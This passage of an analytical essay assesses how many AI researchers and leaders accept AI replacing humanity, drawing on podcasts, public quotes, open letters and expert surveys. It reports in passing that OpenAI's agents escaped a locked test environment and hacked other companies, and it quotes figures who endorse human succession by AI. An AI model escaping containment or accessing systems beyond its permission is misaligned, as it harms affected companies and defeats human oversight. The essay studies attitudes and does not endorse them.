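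Rees, a cosmologist, is the only person in the second row, and he is there because of his episode's title, "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside". Bostrom's episode is titled "AGI That Saves Room for Us", and the title of Aaronson's refers to AI developing our values "Without Replacing Them". Pearce thinks a digital mind is a contradiction in terms, so he is unlikely to want one to replace humanity.

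Some of the guests may endorse replacement despite the zero in the top row, because most of the titles are too vague to tell. "Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place", the title of the interview with Sutton, an AI researcher, could come from someone who welcomes the loss of control or merely expects it. In Hawkins's title, an AI built to "Live Beyond Us" might be one that outlives humans after some disaster or one that displaces them. Grading these people properly would require using what they say at length, preferably in answer to the same question.

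Faggella's question makes the grading even harder. He says the series explores which posthuman intelligences deserve to steer the future. A guest who answers that question will describe what a deserving intelligence would be like, which will sound like conditional acceptance even if the guest believes no machine will ever qualify. Dalrymple, known as Davidad, is one example. He used to lead work on AI with mathematically verifiable safeguards at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government body. In August 2026 he told Faggella that a worthy successor would need wisdom, not just intelligence or sentience. They also discussed whether a "dignified retirement" for humanity could be a legitimate moral option. Someone can take that question seriously, and describe the wisdom a successor would need, without wanting humanity to retire.

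#### How Faggella chooses his guests

Faggella promises listeners "the greatest minds in AI, biology, philosophy, and policy". He seems to invite people for their eminence and their interest in the far future, and guests must also be willing to discuss the subject for as long as two or three hours. A typical laboratory engineer may have the interest, but not the eminence or the willingness to talk for that long.

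Many of the guests are not AI insiders. Rees is a cosmologist, Singer a philosopher, Wilson an evolutionary biologist and Hanson an economist. Only about seven of the 26 have clearly spent a large part of their careers in AI research or at an AI company, including Sutton, Goertzel and Google vice-president Agüera y Arcas. Seven people are too few to give a useful percentage.

Faggella also interviews people who don't like the idea of a successor. His series on AI governance includes Eliezer Yudkowsky and Connor Leahy, who want to stop or slow the race to build superhuman AI, and Andrea Miotti, whose episode calls for a "Human-First AI Future". Bengio appeared in an earlier series. The share of sympathisers among his guests therefore depends on which series one counts. Including the governance guests would lower it, but Faggella chose them too, so the combined group would still not be a random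 sample.

The podcast is more useful for finding conditions that a survey could include. Guests who agree that something might one day deserve to succeed us can disagree about whether it must be conscious, wise, grown out of human culture or partly human.

### The same few names

David Price, who interviewed Lanier for his Wall Street Journal essay, calls the position niche. That agrees with Sun and with Lanier's remark that the believers are few. But Price was writing about people who hold the view, so the number he found is weak evidence of how common it is among AI researchers. Futurism's article about the essay gives Larry Page and Faggella as examples of proponents, and Samuel's article also mentions both men.

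Faggella therefore appears in the coverage of Price's essay, in Samuel's report and on his own podcast. Someone who came across all three might think successionists are common because they had encountered the same person each time.

Sun and Samuel add three new people, not counting those already known for their opinions: the man at the workshop, the man on the walk and the researcher on the balcony. Only the researcher is known to work for an AI developer, and only he is reported to have accepted human extinction. There may be fewer than three new people, because Sun and Samuel both protect their sources. Readers of the published accounts can't tell whether the researcher is one of Sun's two acquaintances, or one of the colleagues who told Critch that humanity should be replaced.

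## What have leaders and staff said in public?

Sun and Samuel had to protect the identities of most of the people they quoted. Public statements are usually attributed to a named person, so we can check the exact wording and avoid counting the same person twice. But most come from people who have an audience and know that investors, regulators and rivals are listening.

### The names that keep coming up

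The table lists the people whom writers on successionism most often name. A first-hand source is the person's own speech or writing.

| Person | Role | Date | Attitude | First-hand source? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richard Sutton | Computer scientist, co-founder of Oak Lab | 2015–2025 | Endorses succession, accepts human extinction on a condition | Yes |
| Larry Page | Co-founder of Google | 2015 | Endorsement, as others tell it | No |
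| Hans Moravec | Roboticist | From 1988 | Endorsement | Yes |
| Guillaume Verdon | Physicist, founder of effective accelerationism | About 2023 | Indifference, if he shares the attitude attributed to his movement | No |
| Daniel Faggella | AI market researcher and podcaster | 2024–2026 | Conditional acceptance | Yes |
| Elon Musk | Head of xAI | 2026 | Unclear | Yes |

Page's position is known only from other people's accounts. For example, Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* reports that he called efforts to prevent AI-driven extinction "speciesist" and "sentimental nonsense".

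The evidence for Verdon is weaker still. He founded effective accelerationism, a movement whose followers want technology to advance as fast as possible. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) reproduces a Business Insider headline claiming that they "Don't Care If Humans Are Replaced By AI". The headline describes indifference rather than a wish for replacement, and it doesn't establish what each follower, or even Verdon, thinks.

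Moravec published *Mind Children* in 1988, before any of today's frontier laboratories existed. The book shows that the view has a long history in AI research, but it is weak evidence of how many researchers hold that view now.

Ginevra Lily Davis has a stronger claim to be an endorser than several people in the table, but she isn't in it because writing about AI doesn't make someone an AI insider. In "The Silicon Man", an essay for Arena Magazine, she describes humanity as a bootloader whose last job would be "to sit back and watch the show", and says any humans who remained would "(rightfully)" feel marginalised.

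### What Sutton accepts

Sutton has said more about succession than any other well-known AI researcher. He helped create modern reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns from rewards and penalties, and shared the 2024 Turing Award with Andrew Barto for that work.

According to Jacobin, Sutton asked an audience in 2015 to suppose that AI killed everyone, and then asked whether it was "so bad that humans are not the final form of intelligent life". In 2023 he said that AI could "displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession". He also told the magazine's reporter that "the light of humanity", by which he meant our understanding, intelligence and consciousness, could go on "without meat humans".

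Sutton said human extinction would be acceptable "if it was really true" that humans were holding the universe back. Quoted without that condition, he seems to approve of extinction outright, but he was saying what would follow from a claim that he may or may not believe.

He gave his fullest account in September 2025, on the podcast of the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel. He thinks succession to AI or to "augmented humans" is inevitable, for four reasons:

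1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Someone could accept every step of Sutton's argument and still hate the conclusion, so the argument alone would show at most that he was resigned to succession. But he went on to encourage people to think positively about it. He described the arrival of designed minds as one of the four great stages of the universe, after the formation of stars, planets and life, and said we should be proud of bringing it about. He also called the present state of the world "pretty bad" and warned humans against feeling entitled to a good future because they were here first.

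Sutton endorses succession, but not every form of it. He told Patel that some outcomes would be bad and that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". It is hard to see how he could guarantee this if the most intelligent beings are bound to gain power whatever the rest of us want. Still, he would probably answer a survey question about a violent takeover very differently from one about succession in general.

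His summary of a talk called *The future of AI* also mixes prediction with approval. He calls AI the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and says that if we see it that way, we should embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". The summary doesn't mention extinction. *What is the future of AI alignment?*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report on another of his talks, adds a moral reason. He thinks it would be wrong to treat powerful AI systems as slaves.

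Sutton is influential, but he doesn't run a frontier lab. After Google DeepMind closed the Edmonton office he helped lead, he joined the start-up Keen Technologies. The Indian Express' *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton's new venture* reports that he and a former student then founded Oak Lab in Toronto. They are betting against the large language models that the leading companies rely on.

Page, Moravec, Verdon and Faggella do not run frontier labs either. Musk is the only person in the table who does, and his attitude is the hardest to grade.

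### The heads of the five companies

Sam Altman of OpenAI has discussed control of AI mostly as a question of how fast to develop it. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked at least two other companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman called this the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He later said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare.

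That remark suggests he cares what happens to society, but it doesn't show whether he would want humans in charge forever. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee, writes that the company has said humans should remain in control of AI *development*. A company could sincerely hold that position and still expect to hand over much more control to its systems once it trusted them.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. We can't infer from this forecast how much he would mind such an outcome. His signature on a July 2026 letter is more informative, because the signatories warn of the risk that AI development could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control" the resulting systems. He could still favour a later handover to an AI that people did understand.

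Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supports having the ability to slow down, according to Stephanie Chan, a research scientist at Google. In another comment on the letter, an engineer at Meta attributes to Hassabis the view that we are "in the foothills of the singularity", when AI would begin to improve itself rapidly. That is also a prediction, and it doesn't show that he wants the singularity to happen.

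Mark Zuckerberg of Meta presents superintelligence as a personal tool that will help people pursue their own goals. In the future he describes, people still exist and decide what AI is for. But he is also describing a product he wants to sell, and he may not have considered what should happen if the tool became much more capable than its owner. His chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, has opposed a handover more clearly.

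Musk's stated position has changed the most. When Page called him a "specieist" in 2015, he replied that he was "pro-human", according to a Business Insider story that Astral Codex Ten quotes. In July 2026, he told The Economist that humans would "no longer be in charge of the world in 10 years". IBTimes UK's *'Humans Won't Be in Charge in 10 Years'* reports that he could see no way to stop AI and put the risk of catastrophe at 10–20%. He thought "incredible abundance for all" was more likely.

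A month later, Musk told staff at Cursor, a company he had bought, that humans would at some point be unable to control AI. He concluded that his own company must build technology to control it automatically before its rivals did, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3.

Musk sounds resigned in his remarks about momentum but approving in his "bootloader" post. Teslo thinks Musk has made peace with the possibility of human extinction. But abundance "for all" presumably requires people to enjoy it, so he may instead be content with, or merely resigned to, a world in which humans survive without being in charge. Being content with that would make him a successionist only under some definitions.

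Lists of powerful successionists often ignore these differences. Oligarch Watch's *The billionaires who think humanity is just a warm-up act* groups Musk with Page, Altman and the investor Peter Thiel as people who have shared or validated "anti-human beliefs". Its evidence includes Musk's prediction that AI bots will be "more human than human", but someone can believe that without wanting AI to replace humans.

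### Two statements with many signatures

Collective statements also let us hear from people who would never give an interview. In 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and other public figures, including Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, signed a one-sentence statement published by the Center for AI Safety. It called for reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* also lists Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and Sutton's fellow laureate Barto as signatories.

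DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg also signed the 2023 statement. In 2011 he said that if a superintelligent machine decided to get rid of us, it would probably do so "pretty efficiently". His signature makes it much less plausible that he was untroubled by the prospect, as the quote alone could suggest.

The second statement, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July 2026. Its signatories, all employees of frontier AI companies, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They were not yet asking anyone to slow down. The statement had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the programmer Simon Willison later recorded 1,324.

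A launch-day copy of the list by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) shows 867 named and 267 anonymous signatories. Of these, 533 were from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division and several Anthropic co-founders, as well as recruiters and salespeople.

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, reproduces Andrew Trask's rough calculation of the share of staff who signed the letter. Trask counted names on the evening of 28 July and took staff numbers from LinkedIn.

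| Company | Share who signed | Staff on LinkedIn | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google, including DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |
| All three | 4% | 26,259 | 1,095 |

The Google figure is especially rough because the signatories include people from elsewhere in Google, such as its cloud business, but 10,219 is far too few to be the whole company's staff.

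### What a signature can rule out

Both statements are evidence that the people who signed them care whether humans survive, because someone who didn't care would have little reason to sign. Such a person might sign to please a colleague or protect their reputation, but the 267 anonymous signatories of the 2026 letter gained no public credit.

Some comments on the 2026 letter are stronger evidence than the signatures. Michael Thiessen, a software engineer at Google, wants to "ensure the future remains human". His colleague Eider Oliveira wants humans to be in control "all the way". Patryk Grzelak of Anthropic writes that developing technology "shouldn't require a leap of faith for our continued survival". But only 70 of the 1,134 launch signatories left a public comment, and many of those 70 wrote about competition, cyberattacks or government power instead.

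Conditional acceptance is much harder to rule out. Someone who believes that a wise and conscious AI should one day replace humanity would probably be horrified by the prospect of a stupid or unconscious one doing so next year, and would want more time to get the successor right. Faggella seems to reason roughly this way. Mowshowitz reports that Faggella supports the letter as a middle path between "international tyranny" and hurling "uncontrollable AGI into the world".

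A successionist could sign the 2023 statement too, because extinction caused by a badly made AI would leave no worthy successor. That statement is still better evidence that its signatories oppose replacing humanity, because they named extinction as a danger, while the 2026 text refers only to systems that humans can't understand or control.

The signatures provide little evidence about conditional acceptance. Suppose a company has 10,000 staff, of whom 9,500 reject succession, 300 accept it conditionally, and 200 either want it immediately or don't mind. If 4% of the first two groups sign the letter and nobody else does, it gets 380 signatures from opponents and 12 from conditional successionists. Conditional successionists are then 3.1% of the signatories and 3% of the staff, but their signatures can't be told apart from those of opponents.

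Even if every signatory rejected every form of succession, we would know the opinions of only about 4% of the staff in Trask's count. The other 96% include people who never saw the letter, disliked involving the American government, or were worried about their jobs, so not signing doesn't show that someone is indifferent to human extinction.

Who signed the letter also depended on more than how much people care about human survival. Anthropic's staff signed at about five times the rate of Google's, but Anthropic also endorsed the letter and its chief executive signed it. Mowshowitz notes that people from xAI were conspicuously absent. They may have disagreed with the letter, or they may not have wanted to sign something their employer had not endorsed.

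The timing probably mattered too. The letter came a week after OpenAI revealed its agents' escape, and Fortune (2026) describes American policy at the time as chaotic, with the government restricting the release of new models under few clear rules. Some employees may have signed because of the hacking, and others because they wanted more predictable policy.

The signatories disagreed about pacing, the letter's main subject. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that one of them, Danny Sawyer of Google, thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good but would rather see a planned attempt than a panicked one. We therefore can't assume that the signatories share a view on succession, which the letter doesn't mention.

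### Is the view commoner at the top?

Lanier said that the believers are few but in influential positions. That could be true even if successionism were no more common among leaders than among staff. If 5% of each group held the view, some of the believers would still be very powerful.

We can't show that leaders are more likely than staff to think AI should replace humanity, because we don't know what share of staff think so. Among the five current heads, either none or one does, depending on how we classify Musk's view.

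If we do count him, one successionist among five heads is weak evidence that the job attracts or produces successionists, just as finding none would be weak evidence against it. If successionism were equally common everywhere, at 5%, five people picked at random would have a 23% chance of including at least one believer. At 10%, the top of Critch's range, the chance would be 41%.

Including founders, investors and famous scientists adds names but makes the comparison with staff less fair. Journalists have spent years collecting remarks by people like Page and Musk, including from an argument at a party in 2015, but nobody has done that for thousands of engineers. A leader who holds the view is much more likely to appear in an article than an engineer who does, so leaders would dominate the list of known successionists even if the view were equally common in both groups.

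Some leaders may also hold the view without saying so in public. The head of a company has customers and regulators to worry about, and admitting that human extinction would be acceptable could be ruinous, whereas an engineer can say it in a private conversation and remain anonymous. But leaders' silence isn't evidence that they hold the view.

The 2026 letter gives a slight reason to doubt that leaders are more indifferent than their staff. Mowshowitz says far more than 4% of the biggest names signed. But he thinks the effort to gather signatures focused on senior people, which could explain the difference even if leaders and staff hold the same opinions.

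The public record supports the claim that a few influential people, most clearly Sutton, would welcome some form of succession, but not the claim that leaders are more likely than their employees to be successionists.

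## Do surveys of AI researchers answer the question?

Reporters mostly hear from people who want to talk, and the public record is mostly about famous people. Survey teams can reach other researchers by sending the same questions to thousands of them from a list.

Several teams have surveyed AI researchers, but none of the questions described below was about whether it would be good or acceptable for AI to replace humanity. The closest questions were about how likely a catastrophe is, whether advanced AI will be good or bad for people, what worries researchers most, and whether an AI's own welfare could matter.

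AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed authors of AI papers four times since 2016. A team at University College London (UCL) asked more than 4,000 researchers what worried them, and the person who sorted most of the answers describes them in Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* Severin Field's smaller survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), looked for the beliefs behind experts' disagreements. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe.) In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders of work on threats to humanity's survival, polled the attendees.

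| Survey | Whom the team asked | Respondents | Response rate | Nearest question or statement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Authors at six leading AI conferences and journals | 2,778 | 15% | Probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Median 5% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Authors at the same six | 1,580 | 10% | The same | Median 10% |
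| Field | Mostly authors at one leading conference | 111 | 10% | Some AIs "may be moral patients" | 57% agreed |
| UCL | Researchers in more than 90 countries | Over 4,000 | 4% | "What worries you most about AI?" | 3.4% named existential risk |
| Summit attendees, 2026 | People going to the meeting | 59 who allowed publication | Not reported | Probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" | Median 25% |

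The response rate for the UCL survey comes from AI Impacts, which ran the other survey, in an *FAQ* that compares the two and defends AI Impacts' methods.

### The same 10% from different people

In 2023, AI Impacts asked respondents how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It randomly assigned each respondent one of three versions of the question. According to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), 1,321 researchers answered the general version. Another version added a 100-year limit. The median answer was 5% for two versions and 10% for the third.

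AI Impacts asked again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The general version of the question got a median answer of 10% and a mean of 18.3%, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Across all three versions, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. Answers varied widely, with a lower quartile of 1% and an upper quartile of 25%, according to Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*

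These numbers are forecasts, and they don't measure whether respondents would welcome the outcome. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants to stop the race to build superhuman AI, and Richard Sutton, who welcomes succession, could both give a high probability. AI Impacts would have published the same figures whether everyone who answered 10% or more in 2024 was appalled by the prospect or content with it.

A respondent can even answer without having any attitude to the outcome. The 2026 paper on language models describes an experiment that put AI Impacts' question to 241 models from 33 developers. The models estimated the risk at 10%, the same as the human median in 2024. The paper suggests that they were probably echoing their training data, including published polls of experts. Their answers don't show that they dreaded human extinction or looked forward to it.

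Asking experts how severe an outcome would be doesn't show whether they would accept it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a study in which 272 experts rated the probability and severity of 24 risks over several rounds. Its examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Someone who thought creating a better kind of mind was worth that many deaths could still rate the outcome as catastrophic.

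#### High probabilities and low concern

AI Impacts also asked how much concern various scenarios deserved, which is closer to asking about attitudes. Some respondents seem surprisingly unconcerned. In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi Mowshowitz finds the 2023 answers contradictory, because he would have "extreme" concern about anything with a 10% chance of causing human extinction.

The 2024 answers show a similar mismatch. According to Portfolio, 46% of respondents thought a powerful AI with badly set goals deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with the 51% who gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment. If the same people had answered both questions, at least 5% of them would have given at least a 10% chance of those outcomes without being substantially concerned about such an AI.

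Some of those people could be indifferent to whether humans survive or stay in charge, but we can't estimate how many from this mismatch because it has other possible explanations. The question about concern covered only the next 30 years, and someone who expects trouble in 2090 could reasonably be calm about 2050. Others may fear the people who use AI more than the AI's own goals, or may have picked 10% because it sounded suitably cautious.

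### Good or bad for whom?

AI Impacts asked another question that seems to involve a value judgement. It told respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. It then asked how positive or negative the overall impact on humanity would be in the long run. Respondents divided 100% among five outcomes, and these were the average answers in 2023:

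| Outcome | Mean probability |
|---|---|
| Extremely good, for example rapid growth in human flourishing | 23% |
| On balance good | 29% |
| More or less neutral | 21% |
| On balance bad | 18% |
| Extremely bad, for example human extinction | 9% |

It is hard to predict how a successionist would rate the replacement of humanity. The question asked about the effect on *humanity*, and the last row gave human extinction as an example of an extremely bad outcome. Someone who welcomed extinction might therefore choose that row, because they could favor extinction and still agree that it is extremely bad for humanity. Someone who thinks of AIs as humanity's children might call the same event extremely good. A person who doesn't care who inherits the world might choose the neutral row.

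Successionists who counted replacement as an "extremely good" outcome would be impossible to spot in the published average of 23% for that category. If 5% of respondents were successionists, and each gave such a replacement a 50% probability, they would add 2.5 percentage points to the average. The other 20.5 points could come from people hoping for cures and cheap energy.

Comparing surveys over time doesn't help much either. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports AI Impacts' 2016 survey, in which the median probability of an extremely good outcome was 20%. By 2023 it was 10%, while the median for an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both years. Researchers seem to have become less hopeful, but we can't tell whether any of them changed their minds about which outcomes they would accept.

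A more recent poll, of 103 AI researchers by the technology publication Cybernews in October 2026, has the same weakness. The Romanian site Playtech reports in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* that 48.5% expected AI to have a good long-term effect on humanity and 9.7% expected an extremely negative one. The 48.5% would include any respondent who counted a flourishing machine civilisation as a good effect.

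#### A suggestive gap

According to the paper on the 2023 survey, as quoted by IFLScience, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 10% or more, depending on the version of the question. A smaller share, 38%, gave an "extremely bad" outcome that high a chance.

If everyone thought permanent disempowerment was extremely bad, we would expect the opposite, because "extremely bad" outcomes also include other disasters. The gap of 3 to 13 percentage points might therefore include people who think it would be tolerable for humans to lose control.

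There are more ordinary explanations, however. People who have to divide 100% among five outcomes may give each one less than they would if asked about it alone. Some respondents may also expect a disaster caused by AI less capable than high-level machine intelligence, a possibility that the question about good and bad outcomes left out. AI Impacts asked each person both kinds of question, so its records could be used to find people whose answers conflict, but not to explain why they conflict.

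### When replacement doesn't count as disempowerment

The poll of summit attendees is the clearest evidence that people interpret "disempowerment" differently. The organisers asked for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100", and some attendees explained how they understood it.

One respondent took disempowerment to mean that humanity had lost control and few or none of our values survived. This respondent did not include a future in which we "deliberately empower a successor species that retains many of our values", even if AIs made the decisions. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it, "even if humans as they exist today aren't around". A third thought permanent disempowerment was quite likely but might not make the future bad.

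None of the three said they wanted AI to replace humanity, and a person can decide not to count a peaceful succession as doom without approving of it. But the comments show that someone who did approve could easily give a low probability of doom.

Two researchers could both think there is a 20% chance of a violent AI takeover by 2100 and a 40% chance of a peaceful handover to AI. If a survey asks how likely human disempowerment is, the one who dislikes both outcomes answers 60%. The other, a successionist who welcomes a peaceful handover and doesn't regard it as disempowerment, answers 20%. The successionist appears more optimistic about humans staying in charge, even though their forecasts are identical.

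A low answer can therefore mean that someone expects AI to remain a tool, or that they expect it to rule and are happy about that. AI Impacts' wording is similarly ambiguous, because people can disagree about whether living comfortably under AI rule would be "severe" disempowerment.

We can't turn the three comments into a percentage, because the organisers published only a selection of comments from people who had agreed to share their answers. One critic also objected that the summit had invited people mainly from one part of the AI safety community. The comments are more useful as a guide to what a respondent might mean.

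### Tools, agents and heirs

Field's survey came closer to covering the beliefs that could lead someone to successionism. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, along with about 100 doctoral students, some of his professional contacts, and fellows of an AI safety programme in Cambridge. The 111 who replied rated their agreement with nine statements about AI and its risks.

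The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated, that AIs would have no goals of their own, and that humans could always turn them off. People who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" expected advanced AIs to develop drives such as self-preservation and thought that researchers should worry about catastrophe. This group was also more likely to compare future AIs to a species than to a tool.

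Successionists don't fit neatly into either cluster. They presumably agree that AI could become something like a species, since they want it to inherit the Earth. But in Field's data, people with this agent view tend to be cautious, while people with the tool view tend to want AGI sooner. An eager successionist would hold the agent view but also want AGI sooner. Field looked at how beliefs usually go together, so a few people with this unusual combination would hardly affect the result.

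Field also asked when we should build AGI, which he defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Of those who answered, 23% wanted it as fast as possible and 7% never wanted it. Among people working in industry, 36% wanted it as fast as possible, but that group had only 18 members. Wanting AGI quickly isn't a sign of successionism, since someone might want it for other reasons, such as the hope of curing a sick child.

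#### Caring about an AI's welfare

The statement in Field's survey closest to successionism was that some AIs "may be moral patients, with their own welfare that we should care about". Of the respondents, 57% agreed and 21% disagreed. Safety researchers agreed most strongly, averaging 4.29 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.29 for academics and 3.21 for people in industry. The survey included only ten safety researchers, so that difference could change a good deal in a larger one.

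Someone who would let AI replace us if it were conscious or had a good life probably agrees with this statement, but far more people can agree with it than would accept replacement. Most people who think a cow's welfare matters don't want cows to replace us. Noemi Dreksler and colleagues (2025) also surveyed AI researchers' views on whether AI could have subjective experience and what moral consideration it would deserve. Those results call for the same caution, because someone can believe that we should treat conscious machines well and also that humans should always remain.

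How Field chose his statements may be more informative than the answers. He used a language model to extract the main objections to worries about AI from transcripts of 42 of Vael Gates's interviews with AI researchers, then turned the nine leading objections into statements. They include the claims that AGI is too far away to worry about and that we can switch off a badly behaved AI, but not the claim that replacement would be acceptable.

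If many of Gates's interviewees had dismissed the danger because they thought AI would be a worthy successor to humanity, that argument should have been on the list. Its absence is some evidence that researchers seldom volunteer it. But the interviewers were not asking about succession, and the statement about moral patients may have come from a few conversations that touched on it.

### What researchers say they worry about

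The UCL team asked researchers an open-ended question, "What worries you most about AI?", and sorted 3,718 answers by hand. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%, followed by other misuse and misinformation. Only 3.4% named existential risk, and another 1.0% named disempowerment, which the team understood as people losing agency or meaning because of automation.

Karanam fairly concludes from the answers that most AI researchers are not preoccupied with extinction, but people can be untroubled by extinction because they don't expect it. One of the 1.4% who worried about nothing wrote that AI is "just a software". That person was dismissing the idea that AI could take over, so their lack of worry doesn't show that they are indifferent to being replaced.

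The question was also only about people's greatest worry. A researcher who thinks human extinction has a 10% probability may still name fake news, because it is already happening. So, as Portfolio points out, the UCL result doesn't refute AI Impacts' figures.

A free-text question gives successionists a chance to state their view. One of the men Jasmine Sun described was worried that "the monkeys" would stay in charge, and he could have given that as his answer. The UCL team's table of concerns has nearly 50 headings, and the smallest covers 0.1% of answers, or about four people. None is for the fear that humans will keep control for too long.

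This suggests that few researchers volunteered such an answer, though some may have. The team might have filed it under "slowing progress", the concern that AI research may stall, which 1.0% of researchers mentioned. Most successionists probably also have more ordinary worries, such as deepfakes, which they could have mentioned instead.

### Who answers, and does it matter?

AI Impacts' critics have mostly attacked its surveys for exaggerating the danger of AI. The 2022 survey had 738 respondents, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* mentions the criticism that this was too few to represent the field. Some critics also thought only a handful of people had answered the extinction questions.

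In 2023, AI Impacts responded to the complaint about numbers by inviting authors from six conferences and journals instead of two. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports the results, describes the survey as the largest of its kind. AI Impacts says each version of the extinction questions had fewer answers than the survey as a whole because it divided respondents at random among the versions. In 2023, at least 95% of respondents answered some version of each of the two kinds of question that mentioned extinction.

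The response rate was 15%. AI Impacts cites a review of 199 surveys that suggests about 10% is normal when researchers invite more than 20,000 people. The more serious concern is that the people who reply may differ from those who don't. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to answer. He told Scientific American that many came from an "AI-doomer" perspective and that some assumed machines would one day outperform people at everything. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face ignored her invitation because she doesn't usually answer emails from strangers asking her to do extra work.

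AI Impacts has good evidence against the suggestion that worried people inflated its survey results. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, and about 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of superhuman machines gave a median probability of extinction or disempowerment of 5%, the same as everyone else.

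But that defence is about the median forecast, which a small group can hardly move. The measured share of people who hold a rare view is much easier to distort. Suppose 2% of researchers are successionists. If they are twice as likely to answer as their colleagues, they will make up about 4% of respondents, and if they are half as likely, about 1%.

The people missing from the surveys could bias a count of successionists in either direction. People who doubt, as Dietterich does, that superhuman machines are possible are probably less likely than average to hope that such machines replace us, so the absence of these skeptics would make successionists look more common than they are. Portfolio reports that researchers at frontier companies are also probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less in the venues where AI Impacts looks for names. If Kulveit is right that working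 on dangerous AI makes successionism more attractive, the absence of these researchers would make successionists look less common.

### How many successionists could there be?

The published survey numbers don't rule out that none of the respondents are successionists, because they could have given every answer without believing that AI should replace humanity.

The surveys suggest a rough maximum for the share of researchers who want AI to replace humans soon or don't mind whether it does. In the 2024 survey, 72% of respondents wanted more research on AI safety. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Someone who would be happy to see humanity replaced, no matter by what, has little reason to give either answer. If people answered consistently, most unconditional successionists should be among the remaining quarter or so.

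Even that overestimates the number of successionists. Many of the remaining people think the risks are exaggerated; 43% of Field's respondents agreed that they were. Someone who expects AI to stay under control can oppose more safety work without being comfortable with extinction.

An unconditional successionist could also want some kinds of safety research. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), an earlier survey, found that 68% of machine-learning researchers wanted AI safety to have higher priority. Its description of safety included making systems robust and trustworthy, which almost anyone who uses a computer could want. So a quarter is not a strict upper limit, though it would be surprising if the true share of unconditional successionists among conference authors were much higher.

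The surveys don't set a useful upper limit on how many researchers would accept replacement conditionally. People who want a worthy successor could support safety research, or sign the 2023 and 2026 statements, to avoid getting a bad one. Their preferred pace wouldn't identify them either, because they could favor slower or faster progress. In 2024, 34% of AI Impacts' respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic about the future, and the same share chose faster progress.

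The surveys therefore don't rule out Critch's guess of 1% to 10%, but they give us no particular reason to believe it. We also can't apply their results to laboratory staff, whom they probably under-represent, or to company leaders.

The surveys are large enough to estimate how common even a rare view is. If AI Impacts had asked its 1,580 respondents directly whether it would be acceptable for AI to replace humanity, and 2% had said yes, the 95% interval would have been about 1.4% to 2.8%. That interval accounts only for chance, and people might have refused to answer or hidden their views. Still, answers to that one question would have been better evidence about successionism among conference authors than all their estimates of the probability of doom.

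## Why can impressions and quotations mislead about numbers?

None of those surveys asked whether AI should replace humanity, so most people judge how common successionism is from conversations and news stories. People voice some opinions more readily than others, listeners remember some remarks better, and journalists print what makes a story. Most of these effects make successionism look more common than it is, but some make it look less common.

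### Who speaks up

People who think AI is the next great step in the history of the universe have a reason to bring it up in conversation. People who want humans to go on existing rarely mention it, because that view is usually taken for granted. A listener will therefore hear from a much larger share of the first group than of the second.

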